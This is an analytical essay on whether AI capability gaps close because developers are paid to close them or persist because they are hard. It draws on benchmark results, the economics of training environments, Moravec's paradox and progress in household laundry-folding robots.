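# Predicting which AI capability gaps close: incentives or difficulty

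## What it means for an AI capability gap to close

An AI model can outdo experts at one task and fall below an ordinary adult at another that looks no harder, and some of these failures outlast several generations of models. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Ethan Mollick and co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for it in 2023, according to *The Shape of AI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing. Forecasters, investors and regulators want to know which of today's failures will soon disappear, and that depends on why they have lasted.

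Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how widely the abilities can differ. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude to find it, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct.

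The other result concerns questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked sedans or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, and the best Claude model answered 44.6%.

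Perhaps developers have had little reason to train models on parked cars and missed buses, or perhaps they have tried without solving the problem. A forecaster who believes that developers haven't tried will expect the failure to disappear soon after customers are willing to pay for a fix, while one who believes that the problem is hard will expect it to last regardless of demand.

### Gaps, incentives and difficulty

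A capability gap is a specific task at which AI systems do worse than competent people. The task has to be specific because AI systems can perform quite differently on similar tasks, such as reading a clock and drawing one. When ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clock faces, appeared in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of them correctly. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that a year later the best score was 66.7%, against 90.7% for people. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested drawing by asking image models for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models in the study got all three right in 34% of their images.

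A gap closes when a public system, meaning one that outsiders can try, reaches a stated human level on the task. Clock reading has improved quickly but is still an open gap by this standard, although Illingworth describes it as closed.

One gap that has closed is on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test that places a system in unfamiliar environments without specific training. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On November 17, 2026, the results table of ARC Prize, which runs the test, showed GPT-6.2 at 100%. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but its score depended heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the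 notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether a gap has closed can therefore depend on the test set-up as well as the model.

Sometimes we can't tell whether a gap has closed because we don't know the human level. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes how Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and sold metal cubes at a loss. In Andon Labs' later *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average. That is clearly better shopkeeping, but we would need to know what a competent person earns in the same simulation to call the gap closed.

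An incentive is any reward for closing a gap: revenue, prestige, a prize, usefulness inside the laboratory or a legal duty. Commercial demand, what customers would pay for AI that can do the task, is one kind of incentive and often the largest. Other incentives can exist even when commercial demand is low. ARC-AGI-3 came with $2 million in prize money, although there is little demand for software that plays its games, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring much more prestige than revenue.

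Difficulty means the money, time and new ideas that developers would need to close a gap if they tried. This is separate from how hard people find the task, as the example of the parked cars shows.

### How a model gains a skill

What makes a gap cheap or costly to close depends on how developers train models, which they do in three broad stages.

The first is pretraining. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, a computer feeds it enormous amounts of text, has it guess each next word, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the right word becomes more likely. A model can learn much more than grammar this way. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each scrambled board and its solution as one long "sentence"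 in a language of 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop. When a model learns to continue such sentences, guessing the next word amounts to choosing the next move.

A model that imitates its training data also copies the conventions in that data. Advertisers nearly always photograph watches at ten past ten, and when Cazzaniga requested images of three clocks without specifying a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the images.

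The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each is typically a request paired with a good response, often one a specialist wrote for the purpose. Fine-tuning works where somebody can demonstrate the task, and its cost rises with the number of demonstrations and the pay of the people who write them.

In reinforcement learning, the third stage, the model attempts a task many times and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This requires someone to build a grader that can recognise a solution, but not to demonstrate one. Toner attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and programming to the good reward signals available there.

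A skill that the pretraining text already covers well may cost a developer nothing extra. For other skills, the developer must pay for examples, graders or both. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that the leading laboratories can now teach a model almost any specific task for which someone has clearly defined good performance, and that the definition is the expensive part because it takes subject experts who are also good at writing specifications. Kruer compares this to processor design, where a typical project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. The ratio is anecdotal and comes from another industry, but it suggests why a task that takes minutes to describe could be expensive to train.

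### When a gap is worth a developer's money

A simple rule captures the developer's choice. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to close the gap succeeds, *V* the value of success to the developer, and *C* the cost of trying. The developer works on the gap when

*p × V > C*

*V* is the dollar value of every incentive for the developer, including prestige, but not of benefits to the rest of society. *C* is the cost of data, graders, computing and staff, plus whatever the same people could have earned the company on another project. The developer pays *C* whether or not the attempt works, so *p* multiplies only *V*. A difficult problem has a high *C*, a low *p* or both.

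Here is the rule at work on three gaps. The tasks and all the figures are invented.

| Invented gap | *p* | *V* | *p × V* | *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the time from photographs of sundials | 0.9 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $400,000 | Leave it |
| Rewiring an old house with a robot | 0.05 | $20 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | Leave it |
| Matching suppliers' invoices to delivery notes | 0.8 | $200 million | $160 million | $15 million | Work on it |

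The sundial project would almost certainly succeed but lose about $355,000 on average, because hardly anyone wants the result. House rewiring has a huge market, but a one-in-twenty chance at $20 billion does not justify spending $3 billion. Invoice matching returns more than ten times its cost on average, so a developer takes it on.

An outsider who tests the public models every year would see the same record of failure on sundials and rewiring. If the outsider assumes that developers follow the rule and have left both tasks alone, they can conclude only that *V* is smaller than *C*/*p* for each task. Either low value or high cost would produce that result.

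The difference appears only when conditions change. If a group of museums offers $500,000 for a sundial reader, its expected value rises to at least $450,000, which exceeds the cost, so work begins. Adding $500,000 to the value of the rewiring robot would not make it worth building. If instead a better training method cuts all costs to a sixth, rewiring costs $500 million against an expected value of $1 billion, so a developer starts on it. The sundial reader still isn't worth building, at a cost of about $67,000 against an expected value of $45,000. A forecaster who had mixed up the two causes would have missed both changes.

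Failed attempts add to the confusion because a company may never mention them. With *p* at 0.8, one invoice project in five costs $15 million and leaves the gap open. The rule also omits spillover, which is improvement at one task caused by training on others. Spillover can close a gap that no developer chose to work on.

The picture questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* present the same problem outside the invented table. Guo and colleagues found that longer reasoning and extra software tools helped only modestly, and concluded that the skill "does not emerge simply from scaling test-time compute", that is, from letting a finished model work longer on each answer. This counts against extra computing time as a remedy, but leaves open what would happen if a developer paid for a large set of training examples of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol scored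 46.6%, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI had worked on such questions or the gain was spillover from other work.

### Evidence that separates low demand from high difficulty

The most useful evidence comes from cases where demand changes while difficulty stays fixed. Clock reading is close to such a case. A clock face was just as hard to read in September 2026 as a year earlier, but in between there was a public ranking, and laboratories care about rankings. The best score rose from 13.3% to 50.1% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and then to 66.7%. Illingworth credits the benchmark, noting that a clock face has a right answer and that anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. That may well be right, but models improved at many other tasks during that year, and a comparison with an equally hard task that had no ranking would make the case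 stronger.

Difficulty ratings also help, provided that people made them before the outcome was known. Afterwards, people tend to judge a task easy because its gap closed, or hard because its gap stayed open for ten years. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists tasks from a 2016 survey of AI experts. One was to translate a text from a newly discovered language using only a single document in both languages. A feasibility forecast, which gives the date when a well-resourced laboratory could do a task if it chose to, works as a difficulty rating free of hindsight.

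Records of past attempts can also help separate difficulty from lack of incentive. Many well-funded failures suggest that a task is hard, while a lack of recorded attempts suggests that people had little incentive to try. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* classes both predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts as hard for people and for AI. The evidence is strong for stock prices, because a great many people have tried to predict them and anyone who succeeded would grow rich. Far less money has gone into the scripts, so the long failure to read them is weaker evidence that they are hard. Such records are also incomplete, because companies announce their successes and tend to keep quiet about abandoned projects.

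The same essay identifies a bias in the choice of examples. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became the rule of thumb that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the rule on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as picking hit songs. Without those tasks, the rest will appear to confirm the rule whether or not it holds for tasks in general. A list of famous AI failures is also a biased sample, because it includes only failures that somebody found interesting enough to write about.

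### Four views

Four views compete to explain which gaps close, and each amounts to a claim about *p*, *V* or *C*.

On the payment view, *V* determines which gaps close. A gap should close soon after a buyer, a prize or a need inside the laboratory appears, and a gap that nobody is rewarded for closing should stay open even if it is easy to close. One Useful Thing gives the example of mathematics, a weakness that AI companies fixed quickly once it became an obvious barrier.

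The difficulty view treats *C* and *p* as the main factors, and predicts that gaps will last until new data or a new method arrives, even when the incentive to close them is strong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes one way to apply this view, which is to estimate how hard a task is to automate based on what training data is available and how hard it is to obtain reward signals.

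According to the verifiability view, progress depends most on how easily and reliably someone can score an attempt, so AI should improve at programming sooner than at business strategy, even where customers value both equally.

On the general-progress view, gaps close mostly through spillover from progress elsewhere, so many should close together when a stronger model arrives, including gaps that nobody would pay to close. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra raises the possibility that skills will transfer from fields where data is easy to collect to fields where it is scarce. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who takes the other side in that conversation, thinks that AI will often have to learn the awkward cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress.

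## The view that gaps close when someone pays to close them

In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan argues that any record of what AI can and can't do partly reflects which problems people chose to work on. He sorts tasks into four groups by how hard they are for people and for AI, and notes that researchers care about only two of the groups.

| Example | For people | For AI | Researchers' interest |
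|---|---|---|---|
| Playing noughts and crosses | Easy | Easy | Low, because programmers solve such tasks every day |
| Playing football | Easy | Hard | High, because people show that the skill is possible, which makes it a good test |
| Searching the web | Hard | Easy | High, because it makes people more productive |
| Picking hit songs | Hard | Hard | Low, because almost nobody makes progress |

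The rule of thumb that grew out of Moravec's remark fits only the two middle rows. Narayanan concludes that it merely reflects which problems AI researchers consider "worthwhile" and can't be used to predict which ones AI will solve next.

"Worthwhile" covers much more than revenue here. Robot footballers have few customers, but researchers enjoy the problem and learn from it. Researchers also consider difficulty. They leave hit songs alone because earlier attempts failed, although a record company would pay well for a reliable method. Narayanan also cites the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete". Such a proof is a strong reason to think that no program will ever solve every large case quickly, so researchers work on approximate versions instead. In terms of the developer's rule, people weigh *p* and *C* as well as *V* when they decide what is worth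 doing. Narayanan's argument therefore shows that people's choices shape the record, but it doesn't show that money decides it.

Narayanan's account of computer vision suggests that demand alone does not close a gap. Researchers had largely established the ideas behind deep learning, the method that modern AI uses, by the 1980s. Many people wanted computers to recognise objects in the decades that followed, but object recognition improved dramatically only around 2012. Narayanan attributes the delay to hardware, because researchers had only recently thought of running AI on graphics processors.

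Narayanan doubts that society needs capability forecasts at all, because new technology takes so long to spread, and he doesn't propose incentives as a better way to make them. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had ample time to plan for drivers who would lose their jobs. Narayanan thinks they wasted it. This is a good argument about employment, but it is weaker for a capability that could do serious harm as soon as a few people had it. It also doesn't help an investor who has to decide today which gap will close first.

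### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Ethan Mollick, writing in One Useful Thing in December 2025, thinks outsiders can anticipate which gaps will close. He advises them to watch the bottlenecks, the weak parts that stop an otherwise capable system from doing a whole job.

One of his examples involves Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of all the research on a medical question. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with supporting software, to reproduce and update 12 of them in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years. The system made fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. Those two limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

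Closing a small gap can be worth a lot of money. If fully automating a review would save $100,000 and only one missing step prevents it, a developer could earn up to $100,000 per review by fixing that step, however trivial it is. So the payment view can explain why companies sometimes work hard on a skill that looks unimportant on its own.

Mollick connects this to the work of Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. On a military map, a reverse salient is a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes used the term for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Once somebody solves that problem, the system can advance quickly because the other parts are already in place.

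Mollick's main example is slide decks. By late 2025, models had been able to read a set of documents and pick out the main points for over a year, but they were poor at turning them into attractive slides. The major AI companies had their models write code that assembled a PowerPoint file, and even the improved versions looked dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text with few spelling mistakes. This let Google's NotebookLM make each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. The slides were much better, although users couldn't edit the pictures.

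The example is better evidence of what happens after a bottleneck disappears than of why it disappears. AI companies wanted better slides, but they were trying to get them through code. Google had many other reasons to improve its image generator, and better slides may have been a by-product.

Memory is a harder case for this view. Language models don't permanently learn from their work, which Mollick describes as a major source of their uneven abilities. Many AI companies were trying to fix this in late 2025, when tests showed rapid gains in mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. Mollick acknowledges that the problem may be harder than researchers expect. A forecaster who correctly identifies a reverse salient can predict where effort will go, but not how long the problem will take to solve.

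### From a missing skill to a training run

If paying closes capability gaps, the money must buy something that improves models, and training data is the obvious candidate. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the recent progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. It finds few algorithmic changes with a massive effect. The main ones are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and both depend heavily on good data.

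If this view is right, a company can choose a valuable skill that its models lack and pay for its next model to have it. The company builds training environments for that skill, or orders them from a supplier, and includes them in its next big training run.

A training environment is a simulated workplace or problem set with an automatic grader. An environment for spreadsheet work might be a copy of Excel containing a company's sales records. The model has to produce a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

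A company could repeat these steps for one skill after another. If they worked for most skills, AI might be able to do most jobs within a decade or so without any new scientific ideas, and sooner if models took over building the environments. But needing this much effort is also a sign of weakness, since a new employee can learn to file an expense report in an afternoon without thousands of graded attempts. If models need separate training for every such task, covering the whole economy could be slow and extremely expensive. To judge between these possibilities, we need to know what environments cost.

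### The market for training environments

Early in 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, published interviews with 18 people in this market. They worked at leading laboratories, newer and smaller ones, and start-ups that sell environments. The sellers had an incentive to describe the market as growing, but the buyers gave similar prices.

A single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. The simulated software cost extra. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. One copy could be used for hundreds of tasks. Contracts were often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars per quarter, and laboratories paid four or five times the normal price for exclusive use of an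 environment.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, had explained why laboratories might accept such prices. All three work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They assumed that a model would soon produce about 500,000 tokens, or word fragments, in each attempt at a task, and that it would attempt each task 64 times. They valued the computing at $15 per million tokens, the price that customers paid for the model Grok 4, since a developer could otherwise sell that computing. One round of training on one task then costs

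*0.5 million × $15 per million × 64 = $480*

A developer that uses a task five times spends $2,400 on computing for it, so it has little reason to save money by buying a bad $100 task. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The typical prices Barber and Denain found a few months later were still a little lower.

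According to the interviews, laboratories first wanted to buy mathematics and programming tasks. Mathematics problems are cheap to make because they need no simulated software, but one interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking, and another said that training on them didn't help much with other skills. Programming remained a major source of demand, but much of the growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder said that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is a perfect fit. The payment view explains why laboratories would concentrate on valuable tasks, but not why they would also look for quantifiable ones.

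Spending on training tasks has another limit. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the current model could already solve at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can partly get around this by mixing easy and hard tasks, because a model that has practised the easy ones may start to succeed at the hard ones. If that practice doesn't lead to any success on the hard tasks, buying more tasks won't help.

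### Spending in 2026

The most widely repeated figure for this market is a billion dollars. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates actual spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from the top of that range would leave Anthropic's spending below half a billion.

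Later figures are larger but cover more than environments. By mid-2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion for the year, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese-language account of a discussion among the firm's analysts. The best programming tasks were selling for more than $10,000 each, which had been rare at the start of the year.

The Information reported that Mercor, a company that pays specialists to produce training data, had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (cited in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, so those companies paid this one supplier roughly $560 million in six months. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to the specialists.

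The six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), although nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

In November 2026 Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Announcing the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Foody (2026) explains the demand: "Labs want models that do economically valuable work". Mercor had bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. These are a seller's claims, but investors and customers have backed them with a great deal of money.

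Computing still costs far more than data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Developers could afford many more environments if they expected them to pay off.

Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If each one needs five copies of complicated software at $300,000 each and 2,000 tasks at $2,000 each, a rough estimate is $5.5 million per occupation, or $4.4 billion for 800 occupations. That is less than half of the data budget that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026. But if each occupation needs 50,000 tasks, the total rises to about $81 billion. Adding computing costs of $2,400 per task would roughly double either figure. The number of tasks per occupation affects the total far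 more than the price of the software, but it is a guess, and it depends partly on how much training a model on one job improves its performance on the next.

### Coding agents and vending-machine agents

In 2025, Claude was a useful programmer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but it ran the small shop in Anthropic's office badly. A difference in developers' effort might explain this gap, since both jobs require an agent to pursue a goal over many steps, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes.

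Anthropic had much more reason to work on programming. According to 许, coding brings in over 70% of leading laboratories' revenue from their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses their models. Laboratories also want models that program well for their own use, and would even if no customer bought a coding agent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The filing warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

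The extra effort went into the software around the model as well as into training. Claude Code can split a large job into parts and give them to separate copies of the model, which helps it keep track of the original goal and avoid long detours. The shopkeeping agent had much simpler support. Anthropic attributed many of the agent's mistakes to this and expected more careful instructions and better business tools to fix them. This suggests that the agent failed partly because less effort had gone into supporting it.

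However, programming would probably have been ahead even with equal effort. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn whether a price was wrong. Agents that have to click through ordinary websites are also held back because a screen full of buttons is an awkward and expensive way to give a language model information. Models have since become much better at running Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but that doesn't settle whether incentives or difficulty explains the gap. Developers may have trained them for business tasks, or they may have improved because of the work on programming.

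### When demand is only visible afterwards

The main objection to the view that incentives determine which gaps close is that its supporters can explain any outcome after the event, so the view doesn't help forecasters. When AI scores on clock reading rose, supporters could point to the public ranking and its prestige. If scores had stayed low, they could have said that nobody needs a computer to read a clock. Many companies are clearly trying to improve AI memory, but supporters could say that gap remains because the reward isn't yet big enough.

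Revenue doesn't solve this problem, because it is partly a result of capability. Customers spend heavily on coding agents because models are now good at programming. They would have spent very little on the much weaker models of a few years ago, even though companies were already paying programmers high salaries. Anyone who measures demand by current AI sales will therefore find high demand wherever gaps have already closed.

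The wages paid for a task are a better measure because they exist before AI can do the task. A forecaster could list 100 office tasks, including dull ones, and estimate how much employers spend on wages for each per year. Engineers who haven't seen those estimates would rate how difficult each task is to automate. The forecaster would also record any prizes, rankings or legal duties that apply, and set the level of performance that counts as closing the gap. If the payment view is right, then after two or three years, among tasks with similar difficulty ratings, gaps should have closed sooner on those with larger wage bills. If wages made no difference after accounting for difficulty, the view would have failed the test.

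Developers order training environments before a gap closes, so these orders seem an even better measure of demand. But developers prefer tasks their models can already solve occasionally, so a large order may reflect low difficulty as much as high demand. A new prize or legal duty gives a clearer test, provided whoever introduces it didn't choose the task because a solution already looked close.

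## The view that gaps last because the problems are hard

On the difficulty view, a capability gap lasts until somebody finds a method that works, however large the reward. For example, families would have paid for a machine that folds laundry in any decade since washing machines became common, and companies have tried to build one, but the gap stayed open. The view helps forecasters only if they can also recognise the hard tasks in advance.

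### Evolution as a guide to difficulty

Hans Moravec argued that computers struggle with things one-year-olds do easily because natural selection has been improving sight and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning. Engineers trying to match those older skills are therefore competing with a much better design. Narayanan doubts that Moravec's pattern holds for tasks in general, but the explanation could still be right for perception and movement.

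Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tries to turn the explanation into a forecasting rule. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly as many as one H100, a widely used AI chip. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a lifetime of learning up to that age takes

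*10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations*

Developers already use at least that much computation to train their best models, and they use far more data than a person ever sees. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the things people still do better.

Those algorithms are ways of learning, because the genome is too small to hold the skills themselves. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores about 100 terabytes. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, enough to specify the brain's layout, its learning methods and some basic instincts.

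Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best for skills that are old and greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old too, but being good at it brought little advantage while everyone else was bad at it. Research mathematics is far too recent for evolution to have made us much better at it. He predicts that AI will master a task sooner if evolution has done little to prepare people for it and developers can collect much more training data than a person sees in a lifetime.

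Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has optimized a skill, so Erdil suggests using the difference between typical people and the best people after equal training. Some mathematicians are perhaps ten times as productive as others, whereas nearly everyone can pick up a cup. A large difference suggests that evolution has not fully optimized the skill and that AI will master it early. A reader of the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are also far better than the rest of us, although they rely on movement. Erdil treats the measure as only one signal among several, and a forecaster using it would first have to decide whether "movement" means walking or somersaults.

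### Erdil's predictions two years on

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research relatively early, along with software engineering, novel writing, music, digital art and much of senior management. He expected AI to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

The forecast for mathematics has been very accurate. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026, a model had solved, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). AI research is moving the same way. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

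Manual work is still far behind. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' abilities for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, the robot held the planks in place while a person drove in the screws. Plumbing an old house is harder than cabling a computer or assembling furniture.

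The order has held, but mathematics and programming are weak tests of whether difficulty explains it. Work in both is also easy to check, and programming is very profitable, so three of the four views would have put them early in the order. Management and novel writing would be better tests, because Erdil puts them early even though success in them is hard to score. However, progress in them is also harder to measure.

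The rule also gives no dates. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), that he expects AI-controlled robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by 2027. If he is right, AI will have learned to do one of the classic hard tasks only a year or so after it solved a Millennium Prize problem.

### A missing ability to learn

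Another argument for difficulty concerns the environments that laboratories buy to train models in skills such as using Excel and browsing the web. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

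Beren Millidge draws a similar conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He compares today's training to the era of expert systems, when programmers questioned specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Now specialists supply worked examples and a model imitates them. Millidge takes the need for so much effort as a sign that models lack the "critical core of learning", so he expected progress to take somewhat longer.

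Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test in which researchers trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge on the importance of data, but the newer datasets were mostly better selections of web pages, so the test provides little evidence about lessons from paid specialists. The relative gains may also differ for large models.

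Patel's best example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks, many of which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved.

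This changes how the developer's rule applies. Suppose, with invented figures, that sorting the dots automatically would save one laboratory $5,000 and a custom classifier would cost $40,000. Nobody would build it, and an outsider would blame low demand. But if a model could learn the job from half an hour of explanation, as a new technician can, the cost might fall to $50. Low demand would then explain why each small gap stays open, but there would be so many of them because learning from a short explanation is a hard problem.

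The argument based on what laboratories buy is weaker. Patel says that a company wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides if it expected to automate AI research soon and let the automated researchers solve the learning problem. But a company might buy training tasks on slide-making because customers will pay for slides this year. At a few million dollars per occupation, the training could pay for itself long before a better method replaced it. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model to use common tools such as browsers.

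### Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes

Household robots are the best-known case for the difficulty view, and surveys of AI experts have used laundry folding as a milestone for years. There is clearly demand for these robots. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for robot cleaners and lawn mowers at $10 billion, even though these machines can do very little. They think many households would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

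Folding laundry is hard partly because cloth has no fixed shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel bends unpredictably and has no single correct place to grip. Physical Intelligence, another robot maker, considers coping with new places and objects a bigger challenge than dexterity, because no two homes are alike.

Better motors and hands would probably not have been enough. Patel notes that people can quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control and do useful work with them. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the home robot Neo has done chores this way, controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. If a person can do the job through the robot's body, most of what is missing must be in its software.

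That software improved quickly in 2026. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the Californian start-up Sunday, gives results for the company's wheeled robot, Memo. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) breaks down Figure's results by chore.

| Chore | Robot maker | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | Rivière and Denain |
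| Folding jeans and other harder items | Physical Intelligence | 75% | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding nine types of clothing in unfamiliar homes | Sunday | 99.1% | Sunday |
| Folding towels in an industrial laundry | Gobano | 99.5% | DeGeurin |
| Making beds in unfamiliar homes | Figure | 67% | Hart |
| Tidying toys in unfamiliar homes | Figure | 40% | Hart |

Each company chose its own test, so comparisons between companies are rough. Sunday's robot made 785 attempts and typically took 2 minutes 13 seconds to fold a garment. The test left out socks and underwear.

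In the autumn, Sunday put Memo into 20 homes that it had never seen. Over several weeks it did 121 rounds of folding, handled 1,860 items, and needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). At the July speed, an average round of about 15 items would take a little over half an hour. The gap is still open by the standard of a public system at human level, because the households came from a waiting list and the robot is slow. But the gap is much closer to closing than it was a year earlier.

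One of Sunday's experiments shows that the difficulty lay in getting robots to work in unfamiliar rooms. The company pretrained versions of its model on different amounts of data from people doing chores, then gave them all the same final training in familiar rooms. Without pretraining, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in the familiar rooms but only 14% of the time in new ones. Pretraining on an eighth of the data raised success in new rooms to 90%, and using all of it raised success to 100%. Each figure comes from 50 trials. A robot that folded reliably in a company's own test room could therefore have failed most of the time in a customer's bedroom.

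Companies spent money to get that data. Sunday raised $165 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.15 billion, according to *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (IT之家, 2026). *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year, partly on paying people to film themselves doing chores. Figure's robots then completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without this kind of data, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

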